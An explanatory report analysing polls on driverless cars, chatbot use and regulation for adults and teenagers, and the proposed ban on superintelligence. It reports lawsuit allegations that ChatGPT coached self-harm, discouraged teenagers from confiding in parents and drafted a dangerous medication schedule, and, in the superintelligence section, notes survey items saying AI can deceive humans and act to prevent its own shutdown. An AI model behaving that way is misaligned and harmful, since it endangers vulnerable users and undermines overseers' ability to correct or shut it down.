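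People are much more optimistic about the future safety of driverless cars than about their safety today. Only 7% of Americans thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person, but 30% expected it to be safer in 50 years, close to the 34% who expected the human-driven car to be safer then. Most Londoners also feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* Gizmodo reports a Gallup poll from autumn 2025 in which 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years.

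People who already think of driving as safe may see little reason to accept driverless cars on safety grounds. YouGov's *Transportation* (2026) surveyed 2,149 adult US citizens between 28 August and 3 September, and 75% described driving a car as very or somewhat safe compared with other methods of transport. Fewer said so of buses (66%) or of trains, subways and light rail (57%, with a quarter unsure), although both have much lower death rates per passenger mile than cars. In the May survey, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, seven points more than said so of a car driven by an average driver.

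### Would people allow them?

In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads. Of these, 62% said they should not, 20% said they should, and 18% were unsure. At least in Britain, this contradicts the common claim that people would allow narrow AI products.

A poll of London five months later found less opposition. The Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's city-wide government, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,053 residents in June. In the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42% opposed the use of driverless taxis in London and 29% supported it. Some of the 20-point difference in opposition probably comes from the wording, because the GLA's question included a "neither support nor oppose" option, which 23% chose, and asked for a view "in principle" on taxis alone. Londoners may also be more relaxed than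 the rest of the country.

In YouGov's May survey, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars, including 49% who wanted much more, while 6% wanted less. Since 51% opposed robotaxis in their own area, at least 20% must have wanted more regulation without opposing robotaxis locally. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% wanted much more regulation, compared with 30% of those under 30.

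Other polls suggest that many people would accept self-driving vehicles under certain conditions. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported in June that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In March, BMG Research surveyed 1,540 people aged over 16 in Great Britain, and a clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before robotaxi services expand, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*. Three in four respondents to the Transportation Heartbeat survey agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. People readily agree with such an attractive statement, so this figure is better evidence of a general mood than of support for local vetoes.

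Some objections have little to do with crashes. In a YouGov poll in May, 59% of Americans chose job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as chose technical malfunctions, and 49% chose the lack of human assistance. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses were also what British people feared most. In the GLA's London poll, however, only 25% named job losses, compared with 48% for unexpected situations, 41% for collisions and 39% for system failure. The GLA let people pick no more than three concerns, which lowers the figure for any concern that most of them would rank fourth.

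### People who have ridden and people who live nearby

People who have been in a self-driving car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. Pew found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. These comparisons don't show whether the ride itself made people more comfortable, but AAA has suggested that it does. AAA Oregon/Idaho quotes a spokesman, Matthew Conde, who expects some fears to "quickly subside" once people have had personal experience.

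Comparing riders with non-riders can't establish that riding makes people more comfortable with self-driving cars, because riders choose to ride. Suppose that 250 people in a group of 1,000 are comfortable with self-driving cars, and that nobody ever changes their mind. When a service opens, 50 of the comfortable people try it, along with 20 of the other 750, perhaps because a friend ordered the car. Now 7% of the group have ridden, the same share as in the Transportation Heartbeat survey. Of the 70 riders, 50 are comfortable, or 71%. Of the 930 non-riders, 200 are comfortable, or 22%. The example reproduces the survey's gap almost exactly, even though riding had no effect on anyone.

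Riders differ from non-riders in age, education and sex. In the same survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. So had 18.1% of people with graduate degrees, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Younger people, men and graduates also express more comfort in general, so the groups most likely to try a robotaxi were probably already the least worried about it.

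Even so, riding itself may increase trust, since an uneventful trip could easily reassure someone who expected jerky steering. If it does, it reassures people about some things but not others. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable, but just as likely to want manual control and community oversight.

Comparing people who live near a robotaxi service with those who don't reduces self-selection, since few people choose their city for its robotaxis. In a March 2026 survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents in cities without Waymo, according to InsideEVs. Similarly, in YouGov's May survey, 22% of people in the American West, where the services are concentrated, were very worried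 about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. However, companies choose which cities to serve, and they have reason to start where people are young, well paid and used to new technology.

Familiarity with robotaxis may do little to persuade people that they are safe. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, and published the results in USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines*. Waymo operates there, but only 5% had used an autonomous taxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Just 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But only 27% gave private cars a good rating for accident safety, and the 12% for Uber and Lyft was not significantly different from Waymo's 9%.

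The ranking changed for safety from harassment or crime. 23% rated autonomous vehicles as safe, second only to private cars, and 17% said the same of Uber and Lyft. Almost all of the difference came from women, 21% of whom considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. The absence of a driver reassures some women about who else is in the car, even though it makes people afraid of crashes.

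A stronger test would be to survey people in one city before and after robotaxis arrive, ideally the same people both times. None of the surveys above does this. National trends are a poor substitute, and they are mixed. The share of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars was 26% in March 2025, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 25% in YouGov's September wave and 32% in May 2026. The last rise is larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is roughly five points. But Zhang and colleagues found that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025, while the services were growing. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that impressions of the brand declined in 2026 while consideration of it rose.

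London could provide a proper test. In the spring, Waymo and the British company Wayve were preparing to launch driverless services there during 2026. The GLA's June poll could serve as a baseline if the authority repeats its questions after Londoners have lived with the cars for a year or two.

### The crash record

The most recent independent comparison suggests that the public's view of current safety is wrong, at least about Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared crashes by human drivers and autonomous vehicles in Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). They had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, and driverless cars'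 crashes were generally less serious.

Robotaxi crashes are hard to compare with human drivers' crashes because the two are reported differently. Human drivers often settle minor scrapes without telling anyone, so official records miss many small collisions, while robotaxi companies report incidents that no human driver would bother to report. A direct comparison would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are. To correct for this, the IIHS counted only robotaxi collisions that the police would normally respond to.

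The comparison's independence also matters because much of the earlier evidence came from Waymo's own researchers, including papers in peer-reviewed journals. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency until the end of 2024, has long questioned the companies' reports that their fleets make streets safer. According to Mass Transit, a trade magazine, Tumlin also argues that robotaxis add to traffic, partly by driving around empty, and so create conditions for more crashes even when they don't cause them directly. Crash rates per mile don't account for an increase in driving. If a city's cars crash half as often per mile but drive twice as far, the number of crashes stays the same.

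Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using human drivers as the safety benchmark. It accepts that being safer than humans is better than nothing but calls this "still an unlivable standard", given how many people human drivers hurt. This is a fair criticism of the goal, but robotaxis are still an improvement on the cars they replace.

All four cities have mild winters, so these figures are weak evidence about driving in snow. A 68% reduction in crashes also doesn't imply a 68% reduction in deaths, which are much rarer. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that average, the chance of it driving m million miles without a death would be e^(−0.012m), which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need roughly 250 million miles without a death to rule out,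 with 95% confidence, that its cars were as deadly as ordinary traffic, and considerably more if there were even one death.

Even so, the gap between the record and public belief is wide. In Los Angeles, one of the four cities, 9% of residents rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents. Nationally, 34% of people in YouGov's May survey thought widespread driverless cars would increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents, while 21% thought they would reduce it. Both surveys came before the IIHS study, so they don't measure reactions to it. They also asked about driverless cars in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of Tesla, which the 68% figure doesn't cover. The USC researchers say they can't tell whether residents distrust Waymo's technology or the way other drivers will react to it.

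Better crash figures would not persuade everyone. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked 2,081 respondents to imagine that autonomous vehicles were completely safe, and trust remained limited even then, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

Federal regulation of self-driving cars in the United States is fairly light. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for how vehicles are built, but manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency does not approve new models before they go on sale. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. States decide whether and on what terms driverless cars may operate, so the rules in California differ from those in Texas. As of the end of 2025, Congress had passed no law specifically for these vehicles. YouGov's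 question on regulation described none of this, so some of the 71% who wanted more regulation may have wanted rules that already exist.

The Teamsters, who represent many American drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a trained human on board self-driving vehicles. California's legislature passed two such bills for heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Having a human operator would address several public worries, including job losses and the lack of help for passengers, but it would also remove much of the financial reason for running a robotaxi.

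Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver used in most crash comparisons, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A 68% reduction against all human drivers therefore doesn't show how a robotaxi compares with a sober, attentive driver.

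## Chatbots for adults and for children

About half of Americans use a chatbot, while few have ridden in a driverless car. Chatbot users mostly look things up, though few people trust AI's answers most of the time. Opinions depend on what the chatbot is for, and parents are least willing to accept their children using one for emotional support.

### What people use chatbots for

In the February 2026 Pew survey that also covered driverless cars, 49% of respondents said they use chatbots and 24% said they use one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The earlier figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so use has probably grown by more than 16 points.

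A month after the Pew survey, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone what they had used AI tools for.

| Purpose | All adults (Pew) | Chatbot users (Pew) | All adults (Quinnipiac) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 42% | 86% | 51% |
| Creating images | 24% | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| News | 13% | 27% | – |
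| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The surveys' categories don't match exactly. For example, Quinnipiac asked about "personal advice", which could include advice on what to wear to a wedding. 27% told Quinnipiac they had never used AI tools, while 51% told Pew they don't use chatbots, probably because "AI tools" is a broader term and trying one once was enough to count. The surveys agree closely on medical advice and companionship.

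Much of the emotional support adults get from AI probably comes from general chatbots. Pew found that only 3% of adults use Character.ai, a well-known service for talking to invented characters, while 44% use ChatGPT.

### Use has grown faster than trust

Quinnipiac asked how often people think they can trust AI-generated information. 3% chose "almost all of the time" and 18% "most of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Since 51% had used AI to research a topic, at least 30% of adults, well over half of those who had used it for research, must have done so without trusting AI most of the time.

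Trust was about the same as in April 2025, although the share who had used AI for research had risen by 14 points. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls this a contradiction, but it may not be one. Someone who asks a chatbot why the boiler is making a noise can try the suggested fix and see whether the noise stops. It is reasonable to trust a tool some of the time if it is often right but sometimes confidently wrong. The trust question also covered everything AI generates, so some respondents may have been thinking of fake videos.

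People who say they know more about AI trust it somewhat more. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 25% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Lack of interest seems to keep more people away from chatbots than distrust does. In Pew's survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy.

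As chatbot use has grown, views of its effect on the country have worsened. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America, and 39% chose each answer. In July 2025, 48% had said good and 28% bad. Both changes are too large to be sampling error alone.

### What adults want regulated

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans in its survey also wanted more regulation.

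Frequent users of AI were much more hopeful about it than other people but nearly as likely to want more regulation. Of the frequent users, 40% were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious. Among people who used AI rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. Still, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, four points below the public as a whole, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. An earlier survey by Navigator Research found that about half of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. If that still holds, around 70% of everyone else must want more regulation, about eight points more than among frequent users.

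These questions are about AI as a whole, not just chatbots. When Pew asked people what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% driverless cars. A poll about regulating AI is therefore partly about chatbots, but most respondents probably have something else in mind, or nothing definite.

Navigator also asked respondents to choose their top two concerns. The most common choice, at 44%, was safety and security, which combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. This option was so broad that the result doesn't show whether the people who chose it were mostly worried about fraud or about extinction. Thirty-five percent chose a category that combined fake content with dependence on AI and the loss of skills among students.

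On false information, Quinnipiac asked more specifically how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements. Of those surveyed, 45% wanted to require disclosure, 38% wanted a complete ban, and 11% wanted no regulation. This is better evidence than a question about whether people want "more" rules, because respondents could choose between two levels of strictness or no rules.

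On privacy, 71% told Pew that greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Opinion on health was more even. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% thought AI would do more harm than good in healthcare and 43% thought the reverse. Neither question covered which rules people wanted, such as whether the law should stop chatbots from giving medical advice, which a fifth of adults already ask them for.

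In answer to a more general question, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of those listed.

### What parents will accept

In autumn 2025, Pew asked 1,458 American parents of teenagers which uses of chatbots they would be OK with. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds would accept their teenager using a chatbot for fun, and half would accept their teenager getting news from one. According to the *TechCrunch* article *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support or advice*, 79% of parents would accept a chatbot being used to search for information and 58% for help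 with schoolwork. Only 28% would accept casual conversation and 18% emotional support or advice, which 58% were not OK with.

At least 61% of parents must have accepted information searches but not emotional support, because the two figures are 61 points apart. The parents were thinking of the same teenager and the question didn't distinguish between chatbots, so the purpose alone changed their answers. This is a clearer test than the British survey of eight AI uses, in which people also preferred LLMs to mental health chatbots but may not have known that the two were related.

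Lower-income parents were more willing than middle- or upper-income parents to accept a chatbot for emotional support (30% would), but less willing than richer parents to accept one for information searches. McClain and colleagues don't explain this, but the cost of counselling is one possible reason.

Many parents don't know what their children do with chatbots. In the same study, 51% said their teenager used one, while 64% of teenagers said they did. According to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

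### Polls on age limits and parental control

The strongest support for restrictions in these polls comes from Canada. In May 2026, the polling firm Leger surveyed 1,848 adults from its online panel. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports that 69% supported keeping children under 16 off AI chatbots and 70% supported keeping them off social media. But Leger's *Most Canadians Want Kids Under 16 Off Social Media and AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 60% were not confident that companies could enforce such a ban. At least 29% of respondents must therefore have supported a chatbot ban without being confident that companies could enforce it.

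An earlier survey of 1,454 Canadians covered milder measures. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 69% wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people, while 6% wanted looser ones. Between 74% and 80% supported specific safeguards, including age verification, parental oversight and limits on data collection. Age verification conflicts with limits on data collection because a company usually has to collect more personal information to verify a user's age. The survey didn't measure which safeguard respondents would give up.

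The same survey asked how concerned people were about seven possible harms to young people. Misinformation concerned 81%, emotional dependence 75% and encouragement of risky behaviour, including self-harm, 73%. These figures are high and close together, which suggests that respondents felt a general unease about children and chatbots. American parents gave much more varied answers when Pew asked what they would allow, so asking about a list of worries is a poor way to find out which uses people object to most.

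When a chatbot harms a young person, 56% of Canadians would hold the AI company primarily responsible, and 12% would blame parents. In the United States, National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) found that 8 in 10 parents of public school pupils wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections for children. The union is an advocacy group, and it's hard to object to "meaningful" protections, so legislators can learn little from the result about which bill to pass.

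### The deaths and lawsuits behind the debate

The public debate has centred on a few deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot, and Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows* lists his case among those that fuelled calls for regulation. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana, a girl in Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, a general chatbot.

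In October 2026, eight states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and dozens of private suits also preceded the eight states' suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

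Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more private suits the same month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. These are allegations, and courts have yet to rule on the October cases.

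OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. An average can hide a small group of very heavy users, who are the ones parents should worry about. If 95 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on a chatbot and five spend 90 minutes, the average is 14 minutes.

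### The laws that followed

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list three already in force, in New York, California and Hawaii. The other nine take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

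All twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for spotting suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content. Several also bar companies from letting a chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the ban to other licensed professionals, including dietitians and attorneys.

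Most of the laws cover only chatbots that behave like people and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. That definition can leave out general chatbots, including the kind Adam Raine used. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

Two newer laws go further. In September, Governor Newsom of California signed one named after Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law.

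New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the other law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) explains that companies may not offer minors a chatbot that claims to have emotions, flatters them or encourages secrecy. The restrictions also apply to any user whose age the company has not checked, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law exempts chatbots offered only for certain purposes, such as customer service or research, but most of these are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. The law therefore appears to cover ChatGPT, though it names no products.

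Congress has moved more slowly. The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act in June by 267 votes to 117 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). The act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. A Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In late October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

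### Where specialists disagree, and how large the harms are

Some policy specialists oppose measures that the public likes. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors and time limits. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, prefers parental controls and a "child flag", a setting that tells apps when the user is a child. It agrees that lawmakers should address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. It also warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which New York has just restricted for minors.

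Other specialists favour strict rules. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum was more cautious, because the law leaves several terms vague or undefined and companies may struggle to tell a banned feature from an ordinary friendly reply. The views of a few people who work on policy can't show what most psychologists or AI researchers think.

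People disagree partly about how common serious harm is, and lawsuits can't be used to measure that. They include only cases in which a family found the conversations and a lawyer took the case, and they leave out teenagers who used chatbots for support without harm. There are roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so Pew's 12% means about 2.5 million have sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The number exposed also depends on how exposure is defined. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy cites a survey in which over 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions.

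OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure measures distress among users. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it.

To measure the harm that chatbots cause, researchers need to compare similar people with and without them. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation, but had no group without a chatbot. Participants who used the chatbot most each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial included no children.

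Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission (JCOTS) for study. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) recommends requiring companies to disclose more so that researchers can gather the missing evidence, and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. The polls show what parents would accept for teenagers, but not whether people think the law should let adults rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

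## The proposal to stop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The chatbot laws limit what companies may offer their users, but they don't stop anyone from building a more capable model. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Pollsters have found majorities for similar ideas since 2023, but the size of the majority depends heavily on which other answers people can choose.

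### What the Statement asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls, in a single sentence, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the proposal has "strong public buy-in". According to its introduction, many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The dangers listed in the introduction range from people losing their economic value to human extinction.

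The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, recruited an unusually mixed group of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among them. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed too, as did the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the institute's newsletter, some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

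The newsletter counted almost 65,000 signatures soon after the release. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. These totals are weak evidence of public opinion, since people could not sign against the proposal.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi places the 2025 Statement between two open letters from 2023 in how much it asks for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety called in a single sentence for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, but proposed no policy. The 2025 Statement proposes a policy, but one that would let companies keep improving ordinary AI.

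### What it leaves open

Even the definition of superintelligence is unsettled. The Statement's introduction refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers only to "most". A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and law, but was worse than good teachers and diplomats at their jobs, might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second.

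The Statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project before it was finished. It gives no test for scientific consensus or public buy-in, so it is unclear whether a narrow referendum win would count as buy-in.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked in the Trump White House, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. According to thezvi, Ball argued that stopping every country from building superintelligence would require a dangerously powerful global body. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone has proved the technology safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

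Supporters replied that a statement of principle can come before a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to implement. An inspector can see a child in a factory, while a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that won't. But his objection applies to particular ways of enforcing a ban, and the Statement doesn't commit its signatories to any of them.

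Because the proposal is vague, people who tell pollsters they agree with it may have very different laws in mind. Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles the approval process for a new medicine. Krishnan thought the proposal meant stopping AI.

### The survey published with it

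Three days before the Statement came out, the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did the fieldwork, and its full report is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm contacted people by text message and through an online panel, and describes all of them as randomly selected. The reported margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the simple formula for 2,000 random draws, so the true uncertainty is larger.

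Respondents read about two kinds of AI in turn. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or treating patients. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI. The firm called people "not bought in" if they would never develop the technology, or would do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable.

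| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total "not bought in" | 56% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |

The 34% is 64% minus 30%. One of the firm's tables gives 57% instead of 56%, as does the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

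Opposition rose only eight points, from 56% to 64%, when the description changed from AI that equals a good professional to AI that outdoes everyone. By comparison, in the British survey of eight uses, concern about driverless cars was 36 points higher than concern about facial recognition. Support fell from 17% to 16%. The larger change was among opponents. The share who would never build the technology nearly doubled, while the share who would build it under conditions fell.

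Some people changed sides in each direction. Of those not bought in to superhuman AI, 18% had been ambiguous or bought in about expert-level AI. This group is about 12% of all adults. Since the net rise in opposition was only eight points, about 4% must have become less opposed when the AI became more powerful. A few of them may have feared for their jobs more than for humanity, but some were probably answering carelessly.

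The wording may have affected the size of the gap. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, which would tend to widen it. They also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. Anyone who believed this had a reason to treat the two alike, though few respondents expected such a fast transition.

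Views of the risks were similar for expert-level and superhuman AI. The most widely accepted reason not to develop expert-level AI, chosen by 64%, was that systems could pursue their goals in harmful ways, and the equivalent figure for superhuman AI was 66%. For the benefits, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no benefit of superhuman AI scored above 67%. Most of this drop may come from the use of different lists, since "competing with other countries", which was on both, scored 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI.

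More than half of the American respondents were unwilling to go ahead even with AI that only equals human experts. This counts against the possibility, which the British survey left open, that alarm about general AI begins only with systems more capable than humans. The firm behind the American survey didn't offer the same answers for a present-day chatbot or a robotaxi, so its results can't show where the reluctance starts.

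### Results by knowledge and use

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew, by listing 16 abilities and asking which ones AI already has.

| Correct answers | Share of sample | Not bought in: expert-level | Not bought in: superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 (high) | 24% | 71% | 72% |
| 8–11 (moderate) | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| 0–7 (low) | 15% | 45% | 49% |

Knowledge made a much bigger difference to opposition than the kind of AI did. Opposition to superhuman AI was 23 points higher among high scorers than low scorers, and high scorers opposed expert-level and superhuman AI almost equally. The figures for expert-level AI are slightly inconsistent, though. Weighted by group size, they average 59%, not 56% or 57%, so the increase in opposition from expert-level to superhuman AI may be closer to five points than eight.

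Part of this pattern may come from the test itself rather than from people becoming more cautious as they learn about AI. The test's correct answers include that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents got either of these right. Someone who already suspects AI of such behaviour scores higher, and is also likely to oppose superhuman AI.

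The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Among those bought in to superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. Among those not bought in, 55% said they had no knowledge or a basic understanding, and 27% had never used AI tools. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%. People choose whether to use AI tools, just as they choose whether to ride in robotaxis, so this comparison can't show how experience affects opinion.

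### How the institute read its results, and a survey a year later

The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Respondents could support more than one approach, so at least 37% supported both, although a pause and slow development are different policies. Regulation "like software" was also more popular than the pause, though few people would call the software industry heavily regulated. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution in each answer.

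The institute's boldest claim, made by Tegmark in the press release, is that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes well beyond the data. Tegmark based it on the finding that only 5% wanted either technology developed "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% includes people who weren't sure and people who would leave development to normal business processes.

In a newer survey at the end of September 2026, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question about AI that would be more intelligent than people in almost every area, from research to persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

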